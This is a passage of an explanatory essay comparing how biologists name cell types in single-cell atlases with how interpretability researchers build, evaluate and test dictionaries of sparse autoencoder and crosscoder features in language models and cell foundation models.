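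After training the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues froze it and fitted a new encoder and decoder for a model it had not included. In tests that left out each of the four models in turn, reconstruction for the left-out model was on average 98% as good as with a dictionary of its own, and the existing descriptions could be reused for it. Biologists do much the same when they place new cells on a finished map, and the risk is also the same, because a concept that the earlier models lacked has no entry in the dictionary.

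The features shared in a joint dictionary can also mostly reflect the form of the text rather than its meaning. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders trained across the layers of four models found between 128 and 405 features tied to a meaning in each model, and between 2,948 and 8,693 tied to characters, punctuation or fragments of words. A revised design raised the number tied to a meaning to between 1,200 and 3,300. The number of meaningful features that seem to persist across layers therefore depends heavily on the crosscoder's design.

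### How a penalty can make a concept look unique

Companies usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further. Researchers would like to know which concepts this adds. In a crosscoder, a feature with a long direction in the chat model and a direction of length zero in the base model looks like a new concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual sparsity penalty can produce this pattern for concepts that both models have. For each feature the penalty is

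$$\alpha f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

and it causes trouble in two ways.

Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, with $f_j = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. Representing the base model's share exactly adds 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the loss, while leaving it out adds a squared error of only 0.15² = 0.0225. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. As a result, a concept that became stronger in the chat model looks like a new one.

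The other error can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2α to the penalty. Two separate features, one for the base model and one for the chat model, add α each. Because the total penalty is the same, the crosscoder may report one concept as two, each unique to one model. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling, and they found pairs of supposedly unique features with identical directions.

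To detect such errors, they checked how well each "chat-only" feature could help rebuild the base model's activations. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder gave 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the check. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising their size largely solved the problem. This rule favours sharing because a shared feature takes up one place, while two separate features take up two. Most of the remaining chat-only features were genuine, including ones for refusing harmful requests and for detecting false statements by the user.

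Crosscoders can also favour shared features over unique ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*) point out that a feature lowers the loss more if it helps to rebuild both models' activations than if it helps with only one model's. They therefore reserved a fixed part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data where the unique concepts were known, this recovered more of them but also produced more false ones. The reserved part fills up even when there are too few unique concepts to fill it, so the number of unique features in such a dictionary is a poor measure of how different two models are.

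Researchers could adapt Antonsson and Melsted's invented batches into a simple control by training a crosscoder on two copies of the same model, with one copy's activations rotated so that the directions differ. Any feature the crosscoder reported as unique to one copy would be a false positive, and the number of false positives would indicate how far to trust the same design on two different models.

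### A technical signal that dominates the data

Some differences between dictionaries come from massive activations, which have little to do with concepts. These are a few enormous values that many language models produce at certain positions in the text. The model uses them to direct attention to those positions when no particular word is relevant. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these values caused 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the activations to lie along a single direction in the middle layers of ten models.

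An SAE can describe this signal in many ways. Suppose the activation is (100, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with strength 100 can reproduce it. So can two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 83.3, because their second numbers cancel. Limiting only how many features are active doesn't favor either version, so the result varies between training runs. If a researcher removes one of the two features, the reconstruction becomes (50, 66.7) or (50, −66.7), which is badly wrong in both numbers and makes the feature look extremely important.

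In five of the models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features, depending on the model, failed to reappear in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A cataloguer who started with the most important features would therefore have chosen almost the worst ones to pool. The standard measure of accuracy was also misleading. The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

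Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. Biologists normalise RNA counts for a similar reason. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Crosscoders trained on Pythia-1.4B improved from 3–4% to 83–93%. Whole dictionaries still differed, though, with only 44–68% of all features reappearing after the correction.

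A penalty on the size of the features also works, because the pair in the example has a total strength of 166.7 and the single feature only 100. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share for the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The same kind of penalty made shared concepts look unique in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, so whether a cataloguer should use it depends on the purpose.

### When the difference is the finding

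Atlas builders mostly want the same cell type to look the same whichever laboratory measured it. Two language models are more like two species than two laboratories. Luecken and colleagues found that differences between species were among the hardest to remove, and that methods that removed them often lost finer biological distinctions. They also suggest asking whether to remove such differences at all, because species, tissue and location can count as either batch effects or biology.

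Safety researchers may compare models specifically to find their differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a feature unique to Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening it changed the model's answers on topics that are sensitive in China. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. A standard crosscoder trained on the same two models found only one broad version of the Chinese feature, which was less exclusive to Qwen. For an audit, Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false alarms to miss fewer real differences, while someone building a common vocabulary would choose the opposite.

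A catalogue can serve both purposes if it keeps each model's own entries and stores the links between them separately, with the method and score for each match. Luecken and colleagues similarly suggest that, when batch effects are very strong, researchers agree on the names of the cells but analyse the uncorrected data. A doubtful match is then easy to undo, because anyone can remove the link without retraining a dictionary. In a fully merged dictionary, if training wrongly makes two models share a feature, there are no separate originals to go back to.

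## How entries get their names

In the lung atlas, the laboratories' original names conflicted in about a third of the clusters. Biologists usually use marker genes to support a cluster's name, which is a claim about what its cells are. A feature's name is a claim about what makes the feature active, and the support usually comes from a language model that has read a few dozen passages.

### Choosing a marker gene

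To find candidates for a cluster, software usually runs a Wilcoxon rank-sum test or a t-test on each gene's activity. The Wilcoxon test amounts to pairing every cell inside the cluster with every cell outside it and counting how often the inside cell has the higher value. With $n_1$ cells inside, $n_0$ outside and activities $x_i$ and $y_j$, that share is

$$A = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\mathbf{1}(x_i > y_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(x_i = y_j)\right]$$

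A gene with $A = 1$ separates the cluster perfectly, and one with $A = 0.5$ does no better than chance. Interpretability researchers use the same number, which they call AUC, to score descriptions of features.

A gene can differ significantly between clusters and still be a poor marker. In a large dataset, a gene that is 10% more active in one cluster can easily pass a significance test, but the difference is too small to recognise a cell by. This would be true even without the circularity of testing clusters on the data that defined them. *CORTADO* notes that the literature has no agreed definition of a marker gene, and Pullin and McCarthy (2024), in *A comparison of marker gene selection methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, compared 59 computational methods for choosing marker genes.

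*Single‐cell marker gene clustering* describes datasets in which sequencing misses most of the RNA that cells produce, a problem known as dropout. Suppose mast cells, a kind of immune cell involved in allergies, make up 100 of 10,000 cells. Because of dropout, a marker gene is detected in only 60% of them, and it is also detected in 2% of the other cells. The marker picks out 60 mast cells and 198 others. Its recall, the share of mast cells it finds, is 60%, but its precision, the share of the cells it picks out that are mast cells, is only 23%.

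If three such genes are detected independently, a rule that requires at least two of them selects about 65 mast cells and 12 other cells, which raises recall to 65% and precision to 85%. The gain is usually smaller in practice because closely related cell types tend to share several genes.

The Cell Annotation Platform is a website where biologists work together to name cells. Its *Mast Cells* entry lists six genes: *CPA3*, *TPSAB1*, *TPSB2*, *KIT*, *HPGDS* and *GATA2*. *KIT* alone would not reliably identify mast cells, since it is also active in the pacemaker cells of the gut wall and the stem cells of the bone marrow.

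The entry also has a field for negative markers, genes whose absence supports the name, though nobody has filled it in for mast cells. Negative markers are most useful for telling closely related cell types apart. Natural killer cells and some T cells share many of the genes they use to kill other cells, but only the T cells should express *CD3D*. Because of dropout, the absence of *CD3D* from one cell is only weak evidence that it isn't a T cell. If sequencing detects the gene in 60% of T cells, it misses it in the other 40%, but it would miss it in all of a group of ten T cells only about once in 10,000 tries. The absence of *CD3D* from a whole cluster is therefore strong evidence that the cells aren't T cells.

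Evidence that identifies a cell type in one tissue may fail in another. *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics* reports on scTab, a classifier trained on more than 22 million cells. Its score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over cell types, ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across 15 organs. This is only indirect evidence about marker genes, because scTab doesn't rely on a short list of them, but a short list seems unlikely to work more consistently across organs.

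### Experts, reference atlases and language models

Bojović and colleagues recommend naming clusters by hand in poorly understood tissues and using automatic tools in well-known ones such as blood. Tools that use marker lists generally get the broad types right but often lack finer ones. Tools that compare cells with a labelled reference can identify finer types but need more computing power. As *scExtract* points out, label transfer of this kind can't name a type that the reference lacks.

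A third option is to give a language model the top marker genes of a cluster and ask it for a name. In *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only ten genes per cluster and still recovered the broad families of cells. GPT-4o also matched the models' names to the experts' names, so the comparison was not fully independent.

Accuracy in naming cell types depends heavily on the test. *CellTypeAI* used a well-known set of blood cells. In *Large Language Model Consensus Substantially Improves the Cell Type Annotation Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and Chen (2026) had several language models deliberate over cells from 26 tissues. *AICellType*, by Cheng, Fang and colleagues, compared 79 language models.

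| Study | Test data | Language models | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CellTypeAI* | One blood dataset | 94.4% (Qwen3), 86.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 70.8% (CellTypist), 54.2% (ScType) |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 datasets | 77.3% | 61.3% (best competitor) |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,130 datasets | 76% (best of 79) | – |

The highest figure is probably the least informative. The blood dataset appears in popular tutorials, so its labels may have been in the models' training data, and the usual analysis finds only eight or nine clusters in it. The figures in the mid-seventies are a better guide to what a laboratory can expect with an ordinary tissue. Even those are averages, and *Advancing automated cell type annotation with large language models* cites a test on another large atlas in which accuracy exceeded 80–90% for most of the main cell types.

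Experts still do better than AI agents on some tests. In *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, a person using CellTypist beat every agent, though the best agent came close. Several elaborate agents did worse than GPT-4o did when it simply wrote the classification code. Most methods did well on heart data and badly on ovary data.

### Several names for the same cell

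When no single annotator is reliable, a project can use several. The Human Reference Atlas, which maps cell types onto three-dimensional models of the organs, runs Azimuth, CellTypist and popV on the same data wherever each tool covers the organ. *Cell Type Populations for 3D Anatomical Structures of the Human Reference Atlas* (Bueckle, Herr and colleagues, 2026) describes the result for 558 RNA datasets with about 11 million cells. The atlas keeps a separate count of cell types for each tool rather than forcing the tools to agree, so a user can see which tool produced a name.

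Experts make the names comparable by linking each tool's labels to the Cell Ontology, a public hierarchy of cell types. They found exact matches for 1,923 labels and linked another 683 to a broader term. Some of the apparent disagreement between tools is therefore only a difference in how finely they divide cell types. The amacrine cells of the retina, for instance, count as one type by broad class, two by chemistry, 25 by shape and 73 by gene activity.

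*The Single-Cell Pediatric Cancer Atlas* describes software that derives a cell's consensus name from labels assigned by three automatic methods. The software looks for the most specific ontology term that covers at least two of the labels. If that term has 170 or more terms below it, the software normally assigns no consensus name. This limit allows "T cell" but excludes "lymphocyte".

Agreement between annotators is weak evidence that a label is right unless they make different mistakes, as is also true of tools for detecting hidden goals. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, at least two will be right 78% of the time. This may be why Yang and colleagues gained so much from combining different language models, while *CellTypeAI* found little benefit in ensembles.

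### The Human Gut Cell Atlas

The gut atlas combines these methods. According to the Human Cell Atlas' *Human Gut Cell Atlas (HGCA) v1.0* page, the atlas is the project's first official reference for the human intestine. It contains 944,390 cells in 502 samples from 265 donors and 24 studies, ranging from the duodenum, just below the stomach, to the colon and rectum.

The team integrated all the cells with scVI, treating each sample as a batch. It then split them into lymphoid, myeloid, epithelial (the gut lining) and stromal (supporting tissue) families, and integrated and clustered each family again. This produced about 500 clusters. According to the Cell Annotation Platform, each cluster initially got the most specific name anyone could find.

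An early release had 959,289 cells and 105 provisional types. According to the Cell Annotation Platform's *New Publication* notice, the website invited gut researchers to vote on the names and debate them. Clinicians, immunologists, stem cell biologists and computational experts contributed, and participants at two international meetings, which the project calls annotation jamborees, worked out a common taxonomy. Version 1.0 has five levels and 94 cell identities. Each entry can include synonyms, a parent type, a rationale and any disagreement with the Cell Ontology, so later readers can see why the cells have that name.

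The team then used the atlas to label 987,466 cells from TAURUS, a study of inflammatory bowel disease, and identified 42 additional healthy subtypes and states. The analysis also recovered gene activity linked to inflammation and remission, which suggests that the mapping had not simply forced diseased cells into healthy categories. In a second test, on lab-grown intestinal tissue, the atlas increased the number of labels for lining cells from 16 to 28.

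Having more labels does not necessarily make them better. The stronger evidence comes from outside the atlas, where two methods that measure genes in intact tissue found the same cellular neighbourhoods the team had inferred, including lymphoid follicles, the small clumps of immune cells in the gut wall.

The atlas also samples the intestine unevenly. The Cell Annotation Platform lists 407,766 cells from the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, but only 9,911 from the rectum. About 22% of the cells come from donors with a disease, mostly Crohn's disease. The part of the intestine and the depth of the sample both affect gene activity, so names for rare rectal types probably deserve less confidence than names for common ileal ones.

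### How language models describe features

A million features are too many for experts to name at a jamboree. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an automatic procedure that costs about $200 per million features. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, from a text of 10 million tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% were never active on this text, so there were no active passages to show Llama for them.

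Researchers then test the description by giving it to a language model that hasn't seen those passages.

| Score | What the language model does | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks out the passages on which the feature is active | Accuracy or AUC |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words are the active ones | Accuracy or AUC |
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength on every token | Correlation with the real strengths |
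| Generation | Writes new passages that fit the description | How active the feature is on them |

Simulation is the oldest of these tests and the most expensive. With Llama 70B, it costs between $3,600 and $18,700 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings correlated 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the cheaper tests seem to match human judgment about as well as simulation does.

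Generating passages from a description, as Tigges and colleagues' agents also did for neurons, is a good way to check whether the description is sufficient. But a model asked for passages about a topic will write typical ones, so the test reveals little about the untypical passages that also activate the feature.

### A label that fits only the strong activations

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 out of a million passages. The language model is given only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and it names the feature "court rulings". The passages that activate it more weakly also include decisions by referees, committees and parents.

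| Strength of activation | Passages | Passages that fit "court rulings" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 95 |
| Medium | 400 | 200 |
| Weak | 500 | 50 |

On the strong activations, the label's recall is 95%. Over all 1,000 passages it is only 34.5%.

Precision depends on the passages used for comparison. Suppose the label also fits 0.5% of passages on which the feature is inactive. A test with 1,000 active and 1,000 inactive passages would contain 345 correct matches and five false ones, giving a precision of 99%. The full million passages would contain about 5,000 false matches, lowering precision to about 6%, so someone who took a match to mean the feature was active would be wrong about 94% of the time.

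A vague label can score higher than a more specific one in a balanced test. The broader label "decisions by someone in authority", for example, might fit 900 of the active passages and 4% of the inactive ones. Accuracy in the balanced test would rise from 67% to 93%, but precision over the million passages would fall to about 2%.

Paulo and colleagues found the same trade-off in real features. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were specific but missed many weak activations, while those based on examples of every strength covered more but were sometimes too broad. They recommend testing descriptions across the full range of activation strengths.

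The best counterpart to a negative marker is a near miss, which for this feature would be a passage that describes someone making a decision but doesn't activate the feature. Random passages are too easy to reject, as they were for the Colorado neuron. Near misses would show where the concept ends, and a catalogue entry could list a few beside the usual top examples.

### Scores that change with the sample

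A neuron's description can also depend on which text researchers examine. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the examples that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores themselves depend on such choices. They took about 250 features from each of two language models and repeated the evaluation while changing one thing at a time. For each change they calculated

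$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the evaluation changes. A value near 1 means that the score mostly reflects the feature. A value near 0 means that it mostly reflects the evaluation. These are the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M:

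| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Low agreement between a feature's scores can be legitimate when the source of the text changes, because a feature for computer code has little to respond to on Wikipedia. It is harder to justify when the text comes from the same collection and only the random draw of examples changes. Yet a feature's score on one draw barely predicted its score on the next. Except in fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance. Average scores changed little, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem.

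Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal it either, since they stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the exact numbers may differ for other scoring models or layers.

Biologists handle this kind of problem with held-out data and several annotators. The table suggests that held-out data matters more here. In detection, scores from different explainer models agreed fairly well about which features were easy to describe, but scores from different samples did not. A cataloguer with a limited budget should therefore probably collect several draws of examples before adding a second explainer. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on new draws, distrusting scores with an ICC below 0.5, and always reporting the text, the number of draws and the explainer.

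### Good descriptions of networks that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the random models' features scored about as well as descriptions of the trained models' features. The gap was wider in the small models, which fits with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

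The descriptions of the random networks' features can still be correct, because a random network represents the same word in a similar way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "return", and a language model can describe it. In a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, scores fell close to chance. So, as with the random GPT-2 of Gerasimov and colleagues, a high score doesn't show that the model learned the concept.

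Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in how many different words activate a feature. They measured this with entropy, which the lung atlas team had used for conflicting names, and calculated it from the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each word. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of about 2.1. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed lower in random models. Entropy is a crude measure, because a feature can respond to many words without standing for anything in particular, but it shows a difference that the usual scores miss.

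In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and constrained the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. They report an interpretability score of 0.87 for such constrained SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones.

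This result means that a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that the directions themselves are right. Learning could still have mattered, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have 36% of its squared length in learned components, and even when the directions are fixed, the encoder can learn when to activate each feature.

These tests are null controls, like the artificial cells of a single type that Song and colleagues used to test clusters. Researchers building a catalogue could do the same by running their whole procedure on a randomized copy of the model and publishing the scores from both models.

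### Whether the benchmarks can rank dictionaries

Researchers choose between kinds of SAE using SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes automatic explanations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its measures. The average explanation score was steady, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 over five repetitions on one SAE. This agrees with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that averages are stable even when individual features' scores are not.

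A steady score can still fail to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. Chanin trained four variants of a nested SAE from three random seeds each and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those measured reconstruction. The explanation score was not among the seven.

Two of the tests did worse, and Chanin recommends using neither. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is a man. Researchers remove the features linked to the irrelevant attribute and measure how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data with known concepts, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features that matter most for recognising one category and checks whether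 recognition of other categories suffers too. Its scores fell at many settings as the SAE trained.

The most reliable test checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a known category. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version, but still had difficulty separating variants of the same design. Chanin could not check explanation scores against a known answer because artificial concepts have no meaning in English, so it is still unknown how well those scores track the quality of a dictionary.

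### Leaving an entry unnamed

A cell annotator can write "unknown", and good software does so when evidence is weak. *Multi-agent AI enables evidence-based cell annotation in single-cell transcriptomics* describes a system that proposes competing names, checks them against the gene data and outside databases, and gives each final name a confidence score. By contrast, automatic explanation of an AI model's features normally produces a sentence for every feature, even when the sentence fits the feature poorly.

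A minimum score for naming features would work poorly where features from the random networks score about as well as the real ones, because a threshold high enough to exclude most of the random features would exclude most of the real ones too. A better rule would probably require a good score on new draws, few false matches among near misses, and some sign, such as higher entropy, that the feature responds to more than one word. Features that respond to a single word could still have entries, labelled as such.

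Biologists can also use a broader name when two methods disagree about details, as the pediatric cancer atlas does. This works because the Cell Ontology already classifies memory T cells as T cells and T cells as lymphocytes. If one explainer labels a feature "Korean tax law" and another labels it "government documents", AI researchers have no agreed hierarchy for finding a name that covers both.

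## Whether an entry shows what the model does with it

A feature's name describes when the feature is active, but the model might behave the same without that feature. In language models, researchers can rarely check a feature's role against anything outside the model. Models trained on cell data are easier to check, because biologists know many of the genes that work together and some that control others.

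Geneformer and scGPT process a cell much as a language model processes a passage, with genes in place of words. scGPT learned from about 33 million cells by predicting the activity of hidden genes. At every layer, both models compute an activation for each gene in their input. For *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Ihor Kendiukhov trained SAEs on all 30 layers across the two models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

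### Matching features to known biology

Kendiukhov labelled the features without a language model. The software took the 20 genes on which a feature was most active and tested whether they included more members of a known group, such as one pathway, than chance would explain. If $M$ of $N$ genes belong to the group and $k$ of the feature's 20 genes do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

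$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{20} \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{N-M}{20-i}}{\binom{N}{20}}$$

If 100 of 10,000 genes belong to a pathway, a random set of 20 genes contains 0.2 of them on average, and four or more only about once in 25,000 tries. After correcting for the large number of tests, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one gene group from five databases. Features that tended to be active together also formed groups with recognisable themes, including cell division, immune signalling and metabolism.

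*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that in AIDO.Cell, another model of cells, about 64% of SAE features had significant annotations, compared with about 34% of raw activations (single numbers in the residual stream). According to *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a post in Nicolas Yanovsky's journal of the project, the SAE had 5,120 features and was trained on one layer, using a standard set of blood cells. The number of genes tested depended on how concentrated each feature was, so the 64% isn't directly comparable with Kendiukhov's figures. Yanovsky also tried independent component analysis, an older method that can't return more directions than the activation has dimensions, and its labels were about as specific as the SAE's. The SAE clearly improves on raw activations, but the comparison with independent component analysis gives little reason to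 prefer it to a simpler decomposition.

Databases can only confirm what biologists have already recorded. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) used a database that listed no biological process for 5,113 of the 8,000 genes that scVI reads. So they also asked an immunologist to judge 20 features and 20 raw dimensions from each of two models, scGPT and scVI, without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret in both models, but for nearly half of them, neither the expert nor the pathway software found an interpretation. The test was small, with only one expert and 20 features per model. The raw dimensions also weren't neurons of a feed-forward block, so the result provides little evidence about whether neurons make better entries than features.

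A feature can also match a biological label for a technical reason. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that features of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer capture technical signals, such as batch effects, as well as biological ones. In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) trained a model and approximated most of what it predicted for hidden genes with a fixed offset for each gene and three numbers for each cell. The most important of the three was sequencing depth, measured by the number of genes detected in the cell. Some cell types contain more RNA than others, so a feature that tracks depth could easily match a cell-type label. In the pretrained scGPT, however, cell type mattered more than depth.

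Testing a label on new data is an easy way to expose weak matches. *LAMBDA* did this for a feature of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Earlier work had linked the feature to prophages, which are viral sequences embedded in bacterial genomes. The feature was cleanly active in the prophages of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else.

### How biologists test more than the label

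Biologists can check a cluster's name by taking a second kind of measurement from the same cells. In one common method, antibodies carrying DNA tags attach to proteins on the cell's surface, and sequencing counts the tags along with the RNA. If a cluster named "CD8 T cells" from its RNA also carries the CD8 protein, the name has support beyond the RNA. The check isn't fully independent, since doublets (two cells captured together and read as one) will look mixed in both measurements.

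Agreement between two measurements is still a correlation. Zhang, Yang and Li used paired data of this kind to test how well models could predict 463 surface proteins with the most closely related RNA hidden. They then replaced the value of every detected gene with the same constant. Three models kept 97–99% of their gain in accuracy, so they needed little more than a record of which genes were detected. Someone who saw only the accurate predictions might have assumed that the models relied on how active each gene was.

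Biologists have to intervene to find out which genes control which others. Suppose the activity of genes A and B rises and falls together across a million cells. A may control B, B may control A, or a third gene may control both, and an atlas could look the same in all three cases. But if a laboratory lowers A's activity, B's should fall only in the first case. Perturb-seq does this on a large scale. It uses CRISPR, a gene-targeting tool, to alter different genes in different cells, then sequences each cell to see which gene CRISPR targeted and what else changed.

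A single experiment that lowers gene A and changes gene B can show that A affects B without showing that A controls B directly. The effect may pass through a long chain of intermediate genes. If every cell needs A, lowering it can also disturb hundreds of other genes by putting the cell under general stress.

### Testing features against gene perturbations

Kendiukhov used Perturb-seq data to test whether Geneformer's features capture gene regulation and not only which genes occur together. The test covered 100 genes whose activity biologists had reduced, one at a time, in K562 leukaemia cells. Of these genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in a public database. For each gene, Kendiukhov ran 20 altered cells through Geneformer and looked for features whose activity differed clearly from that in unaltered cells. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov then checked whether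 the top genes of those features included more of its known targets than chance would explain.

Dampening a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features pointed to the right targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%. A test that wrongly passed 5% of factors would pass two or three by chance, so this result is hardly distinguishable from what a model with no regulatory knowledge would produce. When Kendiukhov retrained the SAE with cells from several tissues, five factors passed, none of them among the original three.

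Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the SAE. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the low score. Both SAEs had the same design, and the database lists only a fraction of true targets. On average, only about 2.5 features responded to each perturbation. With 20 top genes per feature, the software searched about 50 genes for a factor's targets, so a factor with few known targets could easily fail.

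Other tests also found little regulatory knowledge in these models. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) did so by examining the models' attention, without using SAEs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, tested predictions of what happens when a gene is dampened. They paired three pretrained models with a network trained on Perturb-seq data. A simple linear method given the same inputs did about as well. The predictions were good for *RPL6*, a ribosomal gene, because other ribosomal genes in the training data had similar responses. For genes whose effects resembled nothing in training, the average correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.07 to 0.14.

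The models may still contain regulatory knowledge that these tests are too crude to find. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that most gene activity stays the same under a perturbation, so the specific effect is a small part of the data. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) notes that the true regulatory links are often unknown, which makes a model's answer hard to score.

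### Removing a feature

Interpretability researchers can intervene on the model by changing either its input or the feature. Claye and colleagues changed the input. They took the ten cells that activated a feature most and paired each with three similar cells in which the feature was off. They then copied one gene's activity at a time from the similar cell into the activating cell and measured how far the feature's strength fell. This separates genes that switch the feature on from genes that are merely common in the same cells, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with the feature.

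To see what a model does with a feature, researchers can set the feature to zero and let the model continue, which they call ablation. Kendiukhov did this for 50 well-annotated features in one layer of Geneformer. The model's output changed more for genes that fitted a feature's label than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. For six features, the factor was above ten.

Some of this effect follows from the design of the test. A feature's label comes from the genes on which it is most active, and removing the feature directly changes the activations of those genes. A better comparison would remove an equally large random component at the same positions. The same test on scGPT found no specificity, with a median of 0.98, but that run gave every gene the same artificial activity value, so its result isn't informative either.

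In a later study, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured how removing one feature changed the features in later layers. An effect counted as a link if its average across cells was more than half its standard deviation and its direction was the same in over 70% of cells. Four sets of experiments produced 96,892 links. In the largest set, 52.4% of the links between labelled features joined two that shared a biological annotation, compared with 8.5% by chance. But Kendiukhov had chosen well-annotated features to remove, and when the features were chosen at random, the share fell to between 21.5% and 26.3%.

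These links describe causes inside the model, which needn't match causes inside a cell. To compare the two, Kendiukhov checked whether the model's effects had the same direction as measured effects in Perturb-seq data. Raw agreement is misleading here because decreases are common in both. If 85% of the model's effects and 55% of the measured ones are decreases, unrelated effects will agree

$$0.85 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.45 = 53.5\%$$

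of the time. In K562 cells the actual agreement was 52.08%, and chance predicted 52.06%. In a non-cancerous cell line it was 56.40% against 56.05%.

Agreement was somewhat better for pairs in which other experiments had found the transcription factor bound to DNA near its target. In K562 it exceeded chance by 0.89 percentage points, which Kendiukhov treats as a weak but detectable signal. But with 3,545 pairs, the standard error is about 0.8 points even if the pairs are independent, so the difference could easily be noise. The effects inside the model, however, were highly repeatable, with strengths correlating at 0.97 for links found with both 50 and 200 cells. An intervention can therefore reliably show what a model does even when the model doesn't match the biology.

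An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. If two features supply the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even if the model needs at least one of them. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced every active feature in one layer of Geneformer and found extensive overlap of this kind. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no biological annotation, so a researcher who tested only annotated features would have missed them.

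### Strengthening a feature

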